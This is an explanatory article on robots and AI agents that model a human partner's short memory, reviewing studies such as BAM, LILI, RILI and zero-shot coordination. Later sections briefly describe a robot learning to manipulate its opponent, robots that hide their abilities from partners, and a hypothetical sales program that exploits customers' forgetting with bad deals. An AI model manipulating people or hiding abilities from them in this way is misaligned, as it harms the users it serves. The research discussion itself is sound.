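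Neither of the robot's explanations mentioned that its sensor needed a clear view of the door, or gave any other reason, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike reasons. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing a more informative sentence that gives a reason like this. They cite a driving study in which people preferred messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead", which drivers could check by looking at the road.

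## How does an AI agent plan around a partner with a short memory?

The robot that could only push still got 60% of people to turn the table its way, by following a plan based on predictions of whether the person was about to give way. The predictions came from the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model (BAM). *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) used BAM to bring the assumption of a short memory into human-robot collaboration. The paper supports this assumption by citing the game theory discussed earlier, which doesn't test it on people.

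### How the model predicts the next push

A mode is one way of doing the whole task. The table task has two, one for each rotation, so every push reveals which mode its author is following. The model predicts the person's next push in four steps:

1. Take the last k steps and count how often each side followed each mode.
2. Keep only the most frequent mode on each side.
3. If the two sides' most frequent modes are the same, expect the person to continue with it.
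4. If they differ, expect the person to switch to the robot's mode with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise to keep their own.

The model assigns a small extra probability, ε, to moves that fit neither side's mode. These moves do not change the robot's estimate of α, but they do enter the history.

Suppose the robot prefers rotation R, the person prefers L, and k is 3. The robot's last three pushes were R R R, and the person's were L L R. The person has just given way once, but their most frequent mode is still L, so the model expects them to push R again only with probability α. If α is 0.25, they have a 75% chance of going back to L. Once two of their last three pushes are R, their most frequent mode becomes R and the disagreement is over. With k = 1, a single R push would have been enough.

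The length of the memory window, k, affects BAM's prediction only after the robot or the person has changed direction. If the robot has always pushed R and the person has always pushed L, these are their most frequent modes for any value of k, and the person gives way with probability α on every attempt. BAM therefore leaves out the possibility that a person yields because they remember that the robot has not wavered.

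BAM combines bounded recall with inertia, since a person who doesn't switch repeats their own usual move. In the version with speech, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the memory limit more narrowly, as a limit on the steps the person uses to work out the robot's mode.

### What the robot learns from a refusal

The robot can see the table's angle and both sides' recent pushes, but not α. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore use a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a framework for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is visible and part is hidden. The robot's belief about α consists of a probability for each of five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

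The visible part has 734 states, which combine the table's angle with the robot's and the person's modes over the last three steps. With five values of α, the total is 3,670 states. A program computes a near-optimal policy in advance, which gives an action for each visible state and belief about α. During the task, the robot looks up its action, observes the person's response and updates its belief.

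The update is Bayes' rule:

new belief in α ∝ old belief in α × probability of the person's response if that α is correct

The sign ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. After the two sides disagree, the person switches with probability α and refuses with probability 1 − α. One refusal multiplies the equal starting beliefs of 0.2 by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The products add up to 0.5, and dividing them by this sum gives the second row of the table, which leaves out ε.

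| Responses so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two refusals | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Three refusals | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| One switch | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| One refusal, then a switch | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

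The average α is also the robot's estimate of the probability that the person will give way next time. It falls with each refusal even though no individual becomes more stubborn, because people with a high α would probably have given way already.

The first disagreement does not count as a refusal because both sides push at the same moment, before the person has seen what the robot is trying to do. The belief therefore stays uniform.

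The belief reflects every response since the task began, although the model assumes that the person looks back only three steps.

### When should the robot give way?

Whether the robot should try again for its rotation depends on how much better that rotation is and how much delay reduces the reward. Suppose the better rotation is worth 20 and the other 15, each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, and the reward arrives as soon as both sides push the same way. As calculated earlier, one more attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/3.

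With a uniform belief the chance is 1/2, so the robot should insist. After one refusal it is 1/4. Another attempt followed by giving way would be worth

0.9 · (0.25 · 20 + 0.75 · 15) = 14.6

which is less than the 15 the robot can have by giving way at once. Planning several more attempts doesn't help, because each refusal makes the next success less likely.

More generally, if the better rotation is worth A and the other B, the robot should try again when the average α is above

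0.1 · B / (0.9 · (A − B))

With A = 20 and B = 10, the threshold drops to 1/9, and the robot should keep insisting until the fourth refusal. With B = 18 it should never insist, since even certain success one step later would be worth only 18.

The full planner also takes into account that the table needs several pushes, and that disagreeing with the partner can be worthwhile for what it reveals about them. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the example of a table that has to go through a room and then a narrow corridor. If disagreement carries a smaller penalty in the room, the robot might disagree there to find out how adaptable its partner is, even if the person is already doing the right thing. In their experiments, the robot always began by pushing toward its own preferred rotation and gave way once it was confident the person would not.

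The same policy therefore leads to different behavior with different people. In simulated runs, the robot gave way after two steps to a person with an α of 0, while a person with an α of 1 switched after one step. Planning for adaptation on both sides is still uncommon. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works, of which 23 involve no adaptation, and in most of the others only one side adapts.

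### Carrying the table with three kinds of robot

The main experiment had 69 participants, who did the task online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's rotation. They encouraged the other preference by starting with the table slightly turned that way, so that the worse goal looked closer. Each participant worked with one of three robots:

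- The fixed robot always pushed toward the better rotation.
- The adaptive robot used BAM with k = 3.
- The cross-trained robot first did the task with the person and then swapped roles, so that it could learn the person's preference. Afterward it used what it had learned to do the task.

With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up using the better rotation, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the fixed robot used the better rotation, because they could not have moved the table out of the room otherwise.

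If only the rotation mattered, the fixed robot would therefore be the best choice. The argument for the adaptive robot is that people agreed more strongly that it was trustworthy than the fixed one, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). Satisfaction with the team's performance did not differ significantly. About a fifth of the people who worked with the fixed robot criticized its behavior, for instance as "poorly designed". People trusted the adaptive robot no less than the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

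Cross-training is an easier baseline to beat than it looks, because it is designed to align the robot with the person's preference, which gave people little reason to switch. The experiment shows that a robot can insist for a while, change some people's minds and keep their trust. But the researchers didn't test a robot with a much simpler rule, such as "push twice, then give way", which might have done just as well.

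The experiment also provides little evidence about memory length. The three groups differed in the robot's policy, and no group had a BAM robot with a different memory length k. Any memory window gives the same prediction as long as neither side changes direction, so many of these runs would have looked alike with a longer or shorter window. The results are better evidence for treating adaptability as something that varies between people and that a robot can learn about than for a three-step memory.

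### Do people who held out give way later?

Nikolaidis and colleagues next asked 43 people to do the task four times with the adaptive robot. After the second time, the researchers reset the robot's belief to uniform, so that it again tried to lead the person to the better rotation. They expected people who had seen the robot give way to trust it more, and so be more willing to follow it.

Trust rose among the people who had not switched to the better rotation in the first half, but only 13% of them switched in the second. Everyone who had already switched kept to it. The share of people using it rose from 47% to 53%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers' explanation is that people who had finished the task their own way were confident that it would work again. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen. A satisficer would behave the same way, because the result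 had been good enough.

People who trusted the robot more before the task began, and were less confident in themselves, were more likely to switch. A person's α therefore partly reflects attitudes they bring to the task, which are not part of any window of recent pushes.

Another follow-up tested whether adaptability carries over to a different task. A person and the robot meet in a hallway and have to end up on opposite sides, but the robot insists on the side the person prefers. When 65 people did only this task, 48% moved to the other side. The average estimate of α was 0.85 for those who moved and 0.07 for those who didn't.

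Such estimates can make people look more adaptable or more unadaptable than they are. In the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues took the most probable value of α as a person's adaptability. After a single refusal, the most probable value is 0, even though the average is 0.25. If they estimated α the same way in the hallway, part of the gap between the two groups comes from the estimation method.

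Another 58 people carried the table and then crossed the hallway. Of those who held out over the table, 79% held out again in the hallway, while only half of those who gave way over the table gave way again. Behavior in the first task weakly predicted behavior in the second, and the statistical model classified 62.5% of people correctly.

The participants' explanations are more of a problem for the short-memory assumption. One wrote of the robot, HERB, "I knew from the table-turning task that HERB would eventually figure it out." This person was relying on an earlier task, which a memory of only three hallway steps would not include. The researchers had reset the robot's belief between the tasks, so the person remembered more of their shared history than the robot did.

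People had learned from the robot's concessions that holding out works. BAM cannot represent this effect because it treats α as fixed throughout a task and independent of the robot's behavior. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people may become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but they leave the idea for future work.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

When a person and a robot push a table in opposite directions, the table stops, so to finish the task, the robot has to take the person into account. But a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick can ignore the joystick and still complete its task.

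*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) adapts the planner to this situation. In the experiment, 51 participants used a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers made the other bottle the better goal.

The robot received a penalty of 0.32 for each step in which it appeared to be heading for a different bottle from the person's, to keep it from ignoring people. The better bottle gave a reward of 11 and the other gave 10. Leaving discounting aside, the robot gained from holding out for the better bottle only if full disagreement lasted at most three steps, because the penalties for four would total 1.28, more than the difference of 1 between the two bottles.

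The robot also has to infer which bottle the person wants. Moving straight ahead fits both goals, and people sometimes overshoot or push the stick the wrong way. The robot therefore keeps a joint belief about the person's current goal and α, with a probability for each of the ten combinations. An input to the left raises the probability that the person wants the left bottle. If the robot then moves right and the person's inputs turn right too, the probability of a high α also rises.

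Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 went for the better bottle in at least one of three trials, and nine did so in the last one. When the robot instead helped people reach the bottle they seemed to want, only two of 17 changed goals. A robot that always went for the better bottle performed best, but people trusted it less than the adaptive one. Trust in the adaptive robot was not significantly lower than trust in the robot that followed people's wishes.

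The instructions may have contributed to the difference in trust. The researchers told people in the adaptive and helping groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report saying this to the group whose robot always went its own way, and a warning might have made that robot's behavior easier to accept.

The penalty also strongly affected the robot's behavior. In simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot ignored the person altogether when the penalty was below 0.32. At 0.45 or more, it mostly followed the person, whatever their adaptability (α). An accurate estimate of adaptability therefore affects the plan only within a narrow range of penalties, and the designer has to choose the penalty separately.

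### How long should the window be?

Before the main table experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 people and k = 1. Most participants were happy with the robot, but some were strongly dissatisfied. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched back and forth like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. The robot then mistook people who were returning to their own preference for people following its lead.

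The table reconstructs how this happens, using the belief update from above. Both versions of the model see the same pushes.

| Step | Robot | Person | With k = 1, the person's push counts as | Average α | With k = 3, it counts as | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | L | No evidence yet | 0.50 | No evidence yet | 0.50 |
| 2 | R | L | A refusal | 0.25 | A refusal | 0.25 |
| 3 | L | R | A switch | 0.50 | A switch | 0.50 |
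| 4 | R | L | A switch | 0.58 | A refusal | 0.43 |

In step 3 the robot and the person both give way at once, the robot pushing L and the person pushing R, so they still disagree. In step 4 the person goes back to L. With k = 1, the model uses only step 3 as history. The person's new push matches the robot's push in step 3, so the robot's estimate of α goes up. The robot expects the person to follow again and keeps pushing R, while the person keeps pushing L.

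With k = 3, the model also includes the first two steps. The person's most frequent mode is L and the robot's is R, so the same push counts as a refusal. The estimate of α falls, and in the researchers' example the robot gives way.

Nikolaidis and colleagues used k = 3 in the main experiment because they found it accurately described people's behavior in this task. But they don't report how often back-and-forth switching occurred with k = 3, and they didn't compare it with k = 2, k = 5 or the full history. The pilot is good evidence that one step is too short, but it doesn't show that people remember three steps.

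A window of three also corrects the count only when the swapping is brief. If both sides kept swapping after step 4, the person's last three pushes would be L R L and the robot's would be R L R. The person's next push, R, would then match the robot's most frequent mode and count as a switch. Every later swap would also count as a switch.

The person in the example may go back to L simply because they prefer it, without using any memory of steps 1 and 2. A longer window helps the robot in that case because the person's earlier pushes reveal their preference, even if the person has forgotten making them. The best k for the robot's predictions can therefore be longer than the person's memory.

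A longer window multiplies the possible histories and makes the robot slower to detect a real change of mind. If a person who has always pushed L switches permanently to R, R becomes their most frequent mode after two pushes with k = 3, but only after five with k = 9.

Nikolaidis and colleagues say k = 1 was enough in the robot arm experiment because most people who changed bottles did so in response to the robot's previous action. The way the robot tracked the person's goal may also have helped, since it could treat a brief joystick movement as a slip, while the table-carrying robot took every push as a sign of the person's mode. A k that works in one task may therefore fail in another, even if people's memories are equally good in both. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect more complicated behavior in tasks where people think back over a long history or about each other's beliefs, such as poker.

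### Adding the person's intention

If the window partly stands in for a lasting preference, a designer can put that preference into the model directly. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, did this for driving. In their model, a driver's next action depends on three things:

- the current distances and speeds of the two cars;
- what both drivers did in the last k steps;
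- the driver's intention, which is either aggressive or conservative and stays the same during the encounter.

The robot can't see the intention and has to infer it. Suppose that when the robot car starts to move into the other driver's lane, a conservative driver slows down 80% of the time and an aggressive one 20%. If both types start out equally likely and the driver slows down, the probability that they are conservative rises to 80%. A second such response would raise it to 94%. If the robot waits instead, both types keep their speed, so the robot learns nothing.

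The planner therefore gives the robot car a bonus for actions likely to change its belief. Some of these actions are dangerous, such as moving over when the other car is very close, so Chen and colleagues recorded how a careful human driver handled the robot car and reduced the bonus for actions that this driver seldom took in the same situation. Agents in *NestRL* (2026) also learned to probe their partners.

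Chen and colleagues built their model of human drivers by having ten people drive in a simulator. Each person drove eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively. Prediction errors were large when the model ignored recent actions (k = 0) and stopped falling at about k = 2. Chen and colleagues concluded that people have a short memory when they drive.

Their data support the weaker conclusion that older actions may add little to a prediction in this experiment, even if the driver remembers them perfectly. The researchers had told each participant which kind of driver to be and fitted a separate model to each kind, so the models didn't need a long history to infer the driver's intention. The cars' current speeds and positions also reflect much of what the drivers did earlier.

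A two-step window may also cover very little real time. The planner had a third of a second to choose each action, so if the recorded steps were about that long, two of them lasted less than a second. Three steps of the table task, by contrast, span three clicks and the video clips between them.

Even this short window required a large model. Chen and colleagues divided each distance, speed and acceleration into three levels and stored a prediction for every combination. With k = 2, the model had 3⁸, or 6,561, entries for each type of driver. One more step of history would have raised the number to 59,049.

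In simulated encounters where probing was safe, the robot reached its goal faster by probing the other driver than by waiting, and near misses were very rare. Where the cars started close together, probing without guidance caused many near misses, and learning from the careful driver reduced them considerably. But the other cars in these tests followed the same model the robot used for planning, with the same two intentions and two-step memory. The tests included no drivers who changed their minds partway through an encounter or remembered an earlier one.

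## What happens when the memory assumption is wrong, and what can replace it?

Real people, unlike simulated drivers, may not have the memory an agent's planner assumes. A designer needs to know what the agent loses when its partner looks further back than expected, and what the agent could track instead of the last few moves.

### Learning from the last encounter

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, built a learning method called LILI on the assumption that a partner's next strategy follows from the last interaction. An interaction here is a whole encounter, such as one shot in air hockey. The partner keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and may change it before the next. The robot can't observe the strategy directly, so it learns three things together:

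- an encoder, which turns the record of the last encounter into eight numbers that stand for the partner's next strategy;
- a decoder, which has to predict from those numbers what the robot will experience in the next encounter, so that the numbers come to reflect whatever matters about the partner;
- a policy, which chooses the robot's moves given the numbers and maximizes reward over many encounters.

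Because the policy looks beyond the current encounter, the robot can accept a worse result now if that leads the partner to a more convenient strategy later. In air hockey against a robot that always aimed away from the last block, LILI stopped 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a learning method without the encoder. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and LILI got its opponent to shoot left 41% of the time. The maximum was 50%, because the opponent changed its aim after every shot.

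In a much smaller test with a human opponent, one expert took 40 shots against each of two robots, also aiming away from where the robot had last blocked. A simpler version of LILI, which did not try to influence its opponent, stopped 29 of 40 shots, and the method without the encoder stopped 18. Xie and colleagues had meant to test the full version too, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shots were imprecise.

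They also tested LILI with simulated partners that look further back. The robot has to reach a hidden target on a circle. After each encounter the target moves one step around the circle, and its direction depends on whether the robot usually ended inside or outside the circle in the last k encounters. The table shows the rewards after training. Values closer to zero are better.

| Past encounters that affect the target (k) | LILI's average reward |
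|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.74 |
| 7 | −3.23 |
| 9 | −3.05 |
| 11 | −4.49 |

A robot that could see the target scored about −0.56, and the method without the encoder scored about −5.16. LILI therefore performed well with three encounters but lost most of its advantage with 11.

Xie and colleagues gave the encoder the last k encounters in each case, so the robot had all the information it needed and still failed to learn the longer rules. That failure is therefore not quite the effect of a wrong memory assumption. A robot that saw only the last encounter would also have lacked information. If it had ended each encounter inside or outside the circle at random, the last encounter would have predicted the target's direction 75% of the time for k = 3 and 62% for k = 11.

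The robot also takes longer to influence a partner that remembers more. After ending inside the circle 11 times, it must end outside six times before the target changes direction. A robot that expects a response after ending outside once could wrongly conclude that its partner doesn't respond to it at all.

Xie and colleagues expect k to be small for people because of bounded rationality, citing Simon, but Simon's account barely covers memory, as the first section explained. Whether k is small also depends on the length of an encounter. In their example, a driver meets the same autonomous car on a daily commute. A driver who remembers the car braking for no reason a week ago is already using about five encounters.

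### Partners who change how they respond

Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, kept the assumption that people respond to the last interaction but not that everyone responds in the same way. In their task, a robot pushes four colored blocks toward a person, who stacks them into a tower. One person may put the closest block at the bottom, while another may put it at the top. One tower may not be enough to identify the person's rule, so the encoder in their simulations used the last four interactions. Like the robot that estimated adaptability, this robot needs a longer memory than it attributes to its partner.

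The robot first practices with several simulated partners. When it meets a new person, it keeps the moves it has learned and retrains only the networks that predict the person's response. It then picks the learned move that it predicts will earn the highest reward with this person.

In the experiment, 18 people each built 35 towers. The robot's goal was one particular tower, but the participants didn't know which. Over the last five towers, the robot using RILI earned significantly more reward than one using SILI, an earlier method that assumes the partner's rule never changes. With SILI, the robot often left all four blocks at a similar distance, so people stacked them roughly at random. RILI also worked with people who built from the ends inward, a rule it hadn't been trained on.

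But the researchers had told each participant which rule to follow, because they expected that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. The participants also had no stake in which tower they built. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn a rule a person has agreed to follow, but not that it could keep up with somebody who changes the rule on purpose.

Neither study tested whether a robot's influence fades once people notice it. Xie and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows down the first time an autonomous car does, realizes the car had no reason to, and overtakes it the next time. Similarly, some participants held out in the hallway because they had learned that the table-carrying robot would give in. To measure how long influence lasts, researchers could pay people for building a tower of their own choice, tell half of them what the robot wants, and compare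 the robot's influence over several sessions.

### When hiding an ability pays off

An agent's model of memory also affects how much it tells its partner. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied tasks in which a person and a robot share a reward, but the person doesn't know what the robot can do. They call a robot opaque if its behavior leaves the person with the same belief whatever the robot's abilities.

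In the simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2, starting at 0.6, and have five steps to reach a block. The block at 0 is worth 1 and the block at 2 is worth 2. The person can move the pair by 0.2 per step in either direction. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, while a "confused" one can only push toward 0. The person initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. The best plan is opaque, since both kinds of robot head straight for the nearer block.

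The speed at which the person learns helps to explain this. To get to the farther block, both have to head for it from the very first step. Suppose the person tries that and can tell from one move which robot they have. With a capable robot they continue and get 2. With a confused one they turn around in time and get 1. On average the attempt is worth

0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.2

which is better than the 1 they get by going to the nearer block at once. Now suppose that one move toward the farther block raises the person's estimate only from 20% to 40%, although a confused robot could never have made that move. If they go one step further with a confused robot, they can no longer get back in time. Continuing therefore seems to be worth 0.4 · 2 = 0.8, so they turn around and the robot's signal has achieved nothing.

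In a longer task, further signals would take a person with a good memory to 60% and then 80%. Someone who forgets everything between steps would start again from 20% each time and never get past 40%. Sagheb and colleagues simulated such people and cited BAM, along with Aumann and Sorin, for the idea. In a simulation with a robot arm, opaque behavior was the best choice in more starting situations with a forgetful partner than with an ideal learner. It was the best choice less often as tasks got longer.

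A designer who wrongly assumes that a robot's human partner is forgetful could build a robot that hides useful information. Each short task might still go well, but the person would never discover an ability they could have relied on for the rest of the day.

Two experiments compared opaque robots with robots that deliberately revealed their abilities. In one, 30 people shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time. In the other, 13 people built towers with a robot arm. Both groups scored higher with the opaque robot and had no clear preference between the two. People correctly identified whether the arm was capable 75% of the time when it revealed its abilities, compared with 48% when it was opaque, which is about chance.

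These experiments didn't vary how much people could remember, so they support opacity in short tasks but not the claim about forgetful partners. Sagheb and colleagues suggest another reason for the higher scores, which is that the opaque arm was easier to predict because it chose the same block whatever its abilities.

The same planning methods can be used against people when interests differ. In LILI, the robot maximizes its own reward, and it learned to manipulate an opponent. Suppose customers agree to a large purchase only if they can't remember a bad deal, and they remember only the last three deals. A sales program that modeled this could follow every bad large deal with three fair small ones, then offer another bad large deal once customers had forgotten the first. Showing customers the full record of deals might remove some of the program's advantage.

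### What else can an agent keep track of?

A window of recent moves is only one way to summarize a shared history. The table compares six alternatives.

| Approach | What the agent stores about its partner | How the designer fits it | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | One number | Ratings, or how often people step in | 75 rated their trust in an aid |
| Learned abilities | Which of the robot's actions the person understands | A fixed chance of learning after each action | 60 worked with a robot |
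| Memory decay | A rate of forgetting, and what the person may still remember | Inferred from the person's moves | None |
| Stored experiences | Past situations, the person's choices and their results | Standard settings, or fitted to each person | 194 worked with programs |
| Training partners with human limits | No estimate of memory | Limits taken from research on reaction and perception | 20 played alone |
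| Varied training partners | No estimate of memory | Partners that learn to avoid certain situations | 40 worked with programs |

Xie and colleagues cite *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), as an example of a robot that influences people through their trust. A trust score needs even less storage than a short window of recent events. The effect of a failure can also last much longer in a trust score if failures lower it faster than successes restore it, as in the experiment with the image-recognition aid.

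A single trust score omits the reason for the trust. If a robot has broken two glasses but never dropped a bottle, a person may let it carry bottles but stop it whenever it reaches for a glass. A model with only one trust score would predict the same response to both.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) avoids assuming that people rely on recent information. Its model tracks what the person has learned about each of the robot's actions. After the robot tries an action, the person learns its consequences with some probability and never forgets them. The person acts on mistaken beliefs about the robot until they learn an action's consequences, and from then on chooses the best response to that action.

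In the experiment, a person and a robot cleared a table together three times. The person didn't know that the robot might knock a bin off the table, or that it couldn't lift the farther bottle while the bottle was full of water. The results table shows how many objects ended up in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
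| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the closer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed a 90% chance that the person learns from a failure. If the robot goes for both bottles every time, the expected number of objects is 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. The robot deliberately fails in the first round because the failure teaches the person to empty the bottle.

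They compared this plan with one based on the assumption that a person who learns anything learns everything. Under that assumption, the robot should start with the closer bottle, which earns 1 right away, and then go for both, for an expected total of 8.56 objects. But if people learn only about the action they have seen, the second round yields nothing and the expected total is 4.6.

With 60 participants, the robot that expected people to learn about one action at a time scored 42% higher than the other. It scored 52% higher in a version where the experimenter asked people after each round how they would respond next time and entered the answer into the program. Both differences were smaller than the calculated 64%, partly because some people emptied the bottle without having seen the failure. Two of them said there had been enough time to do it.

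The experiment supports the idea that people learn about specific actions, but it provides little evidence that they never forget, because nobody had to remember anything for more than two rounds. Tracking each action separately also takes much more computation as the number of actions grows. Each action can be new, possibly learned or certainly learned, so ten actions give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Planning becomes much easier if the robot can find out whether the person has learned. Once the person understands one of the robot's actions, the best plan is to keep using the most rewarding action they understand.

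### Modeling memory directly

An assistant that helps forgetful people has to predict what they still know. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward. On every step, each remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability θ, the rate of forgetting. The simulated person takes this weakness into account when planning:

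- with θ = 0, they look at the object once and go straight to the correct arm;
- with θ = 0.4, they stay to look at it several times;
- with θ = 0.7, they go back to check when they have forgotten;
- with θ = 1, they don't look at all and guess.

Looking more than once helps because a single sighting may be forgotten. With θ = 0.4, one sighting has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of surviving five steps. Three sightings of the same age have about a 22% chance that at least one survives. Older observations matter less on average, as they do with recency weighting, but here each one is either remembered intact or forgotten entirely.

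The assistant infers θ by comparing the person's moves with what people with different rates would do. For example, someone with θ = 0.7 is quite likely to go back and check, which someone with a perfect memory is unlikely to do. The assistant can't see what the person remembers, so for each candidate rate it simulates many possible states of their memory and gives more weight to those that explain the latest move. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the assistant had trouble distinguishing rates of 0.4 and 0.6 at first. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps.

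The assistant could then do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people alone if θ was 0.3 or less. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it used both reminders and advice. From 0.9 upward it relied more on direct advice, because these people would forget a reminder almost immediately. A model that records only the last k moves gives the assistant no basis for choosing between a reminder and advice, since it doesn't represent what the person knows.

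These people were all simulated, and the assistant knew everything about how they forgot except the value of θ. A real person might go back for another reason, such as suspecting that someone has moved the object. This is the ambiguity between forgetting and expecting change discussed earlier. Reminding the person of what they saw before would help little if they doubt it is still true.

In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez tested a richer model of memory with people. The model comes from instance-based learning, a theory that people store each experience as a situation, a choice and a result. It holds that they judge an option by averaging the results of past experiences, giving more weight to experiences that are recent, frequent or similar to the current situation.

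The influence of an experience doesn't shrink by a constant factor in this theory. Leaving aside similarity and random noise, the standard settings give an experience from n trials ago a weight of about

n^(−1.41)

relative to the latest one. The weight drops to 38% after one further trial, to 10% at five trials and to 4% at ten. With a constant discount of 0.38 per trial, the last figure would be below 0.02%. After 90 trials, the latest experience has about 38% of the total weight, and everything more than ten trials old still has about 20%. The theory therefore allows for a strong response to the latest outcome without ruling out old memories.

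Seow and colleagues combined this with levels of reasoning. A level-1 program learned which of its own choices paid off and ignored its partner. A level-2 program used a level-1 model to predict its partner's next choice, then picked the best response. In the task, a medic and a firefighter tried to rescue as many people as possible from a burning building. Each chose one of two rooms without communicating, and whether it was better to choose the same room varied. When two programs were paired, a level-1 program with a level-2 program did best.

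With 194 people as partners, the level-2 program lost its advantage. On a scale from the worst to the best possible result, teams scored 0.64 with the level-2 program and 0.65 with the level-1 program, compared with 0.54 with a random partner and 0.86 with an optimal one. The level-2 program often predicted people's choices incorrectly. With standard settings, its model of the partner matched at most 65% of them, when guessing would match about half.

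After the experiment, the researchers fitted the model's settings to each person and matched 80% of their choices by the fifth of 30 blocks of trials. In simulations that replayed the participants' recorded choices, the fitted level-2 program did better in situations where the two partners should split up. But the model was fitted to the same choices it was tested on, and replayed choices can't change in response to a partner who behaves differently. It is still an open question whether an agent could learn these settings from someone while working with them.

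Seow and colleagues also hid the partner's choices to keep participants from reasoning about the program, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people remember a partner's moves.

### Training without a model of human memory

A designer can also train the agent with many different partners instead of describing the person, hoping it will be ready for anyone. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, because the agent gets no practice with the partner it will meet. Agents that practice only with copies of themselves tend to develop habits that no one else shares. In a task where four agents had to reach four different destinations, such agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other training runs.

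Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, trained agents alongside partners with some human limits. The task is to land a spacecraft, with one player controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The training partners see the game about a tenth of a second late, need further time to press a key, and can't act again immediately. They also miss small changes in speed and angle.

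None of these limits concerns memory, so "cognitively constrained" means something different here from bounded recall. The partners' neural networks carry information from one moment to the next, which helps them cope with the delays.

In a pilot study, 20 people played alone, and the constrained partners played more like them than the unconstrained partners did on 15 of 22 measures. For example, people pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and the unconstrained ones 6.12 times. The constrained partners still corrected a tilt about twice as fast as people did, in 131 milliseconds compared with 286.

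Agents trained with these partners performed about as well as the best alternatives when paired with four kinds of new simulated partners. They averaged 251 points, compared with 252 and 244 for two methods that train agents with populations of ordinary programs. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people but haven't run it, so they don't know whether training with partners that have human limits helps an agent work with humans.

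Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained an agent without using a theory of human thinking. They penalized its training partners for coming near certain situations, such as a particular position in a kitchen. Each partner then had to find another way to do the job, and the agent learned to work with all of them. The method gradually stopped blocking situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate. In the task with four destinations, the method raised the score with agents from other training runs to 957.

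Kang and colleagues also tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes in a cramped kitchen. In one layout, their agents scored 168 when paired with agents from other training runs, compared with 107 for the best competing method. Without the blocked partners, their score fell to 38.

Forty people then played 60-second games with agents trained by this method and by several others. The new method had the highest scores in all five kitchens. People also collided with its agents less often per delivery and rated the cooperation smoother.

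An agent can therefore work well with people for a minute without an estimate of their memory. But there is little to remember in a minute, and Kang and colleagues didn't compare their agents with any that had such an estimate. The results may not carry over to a partnership of several weeks. Loftin and Oliehoek's result also implies that varied training can't prepare an agent for every possible partner.

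### Can language models stand in for people?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so a designer may want to use language models instead. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared the choices of 110 people with those of two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each person or model chose between two options 100 times and saw both options' payoffs after each choice.

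On average, the models' choices resembled people's. One task offered a choice between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10. The gamble loses slightly on average, but people took it 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90% of the time, as if the rare loss hardly mattered.

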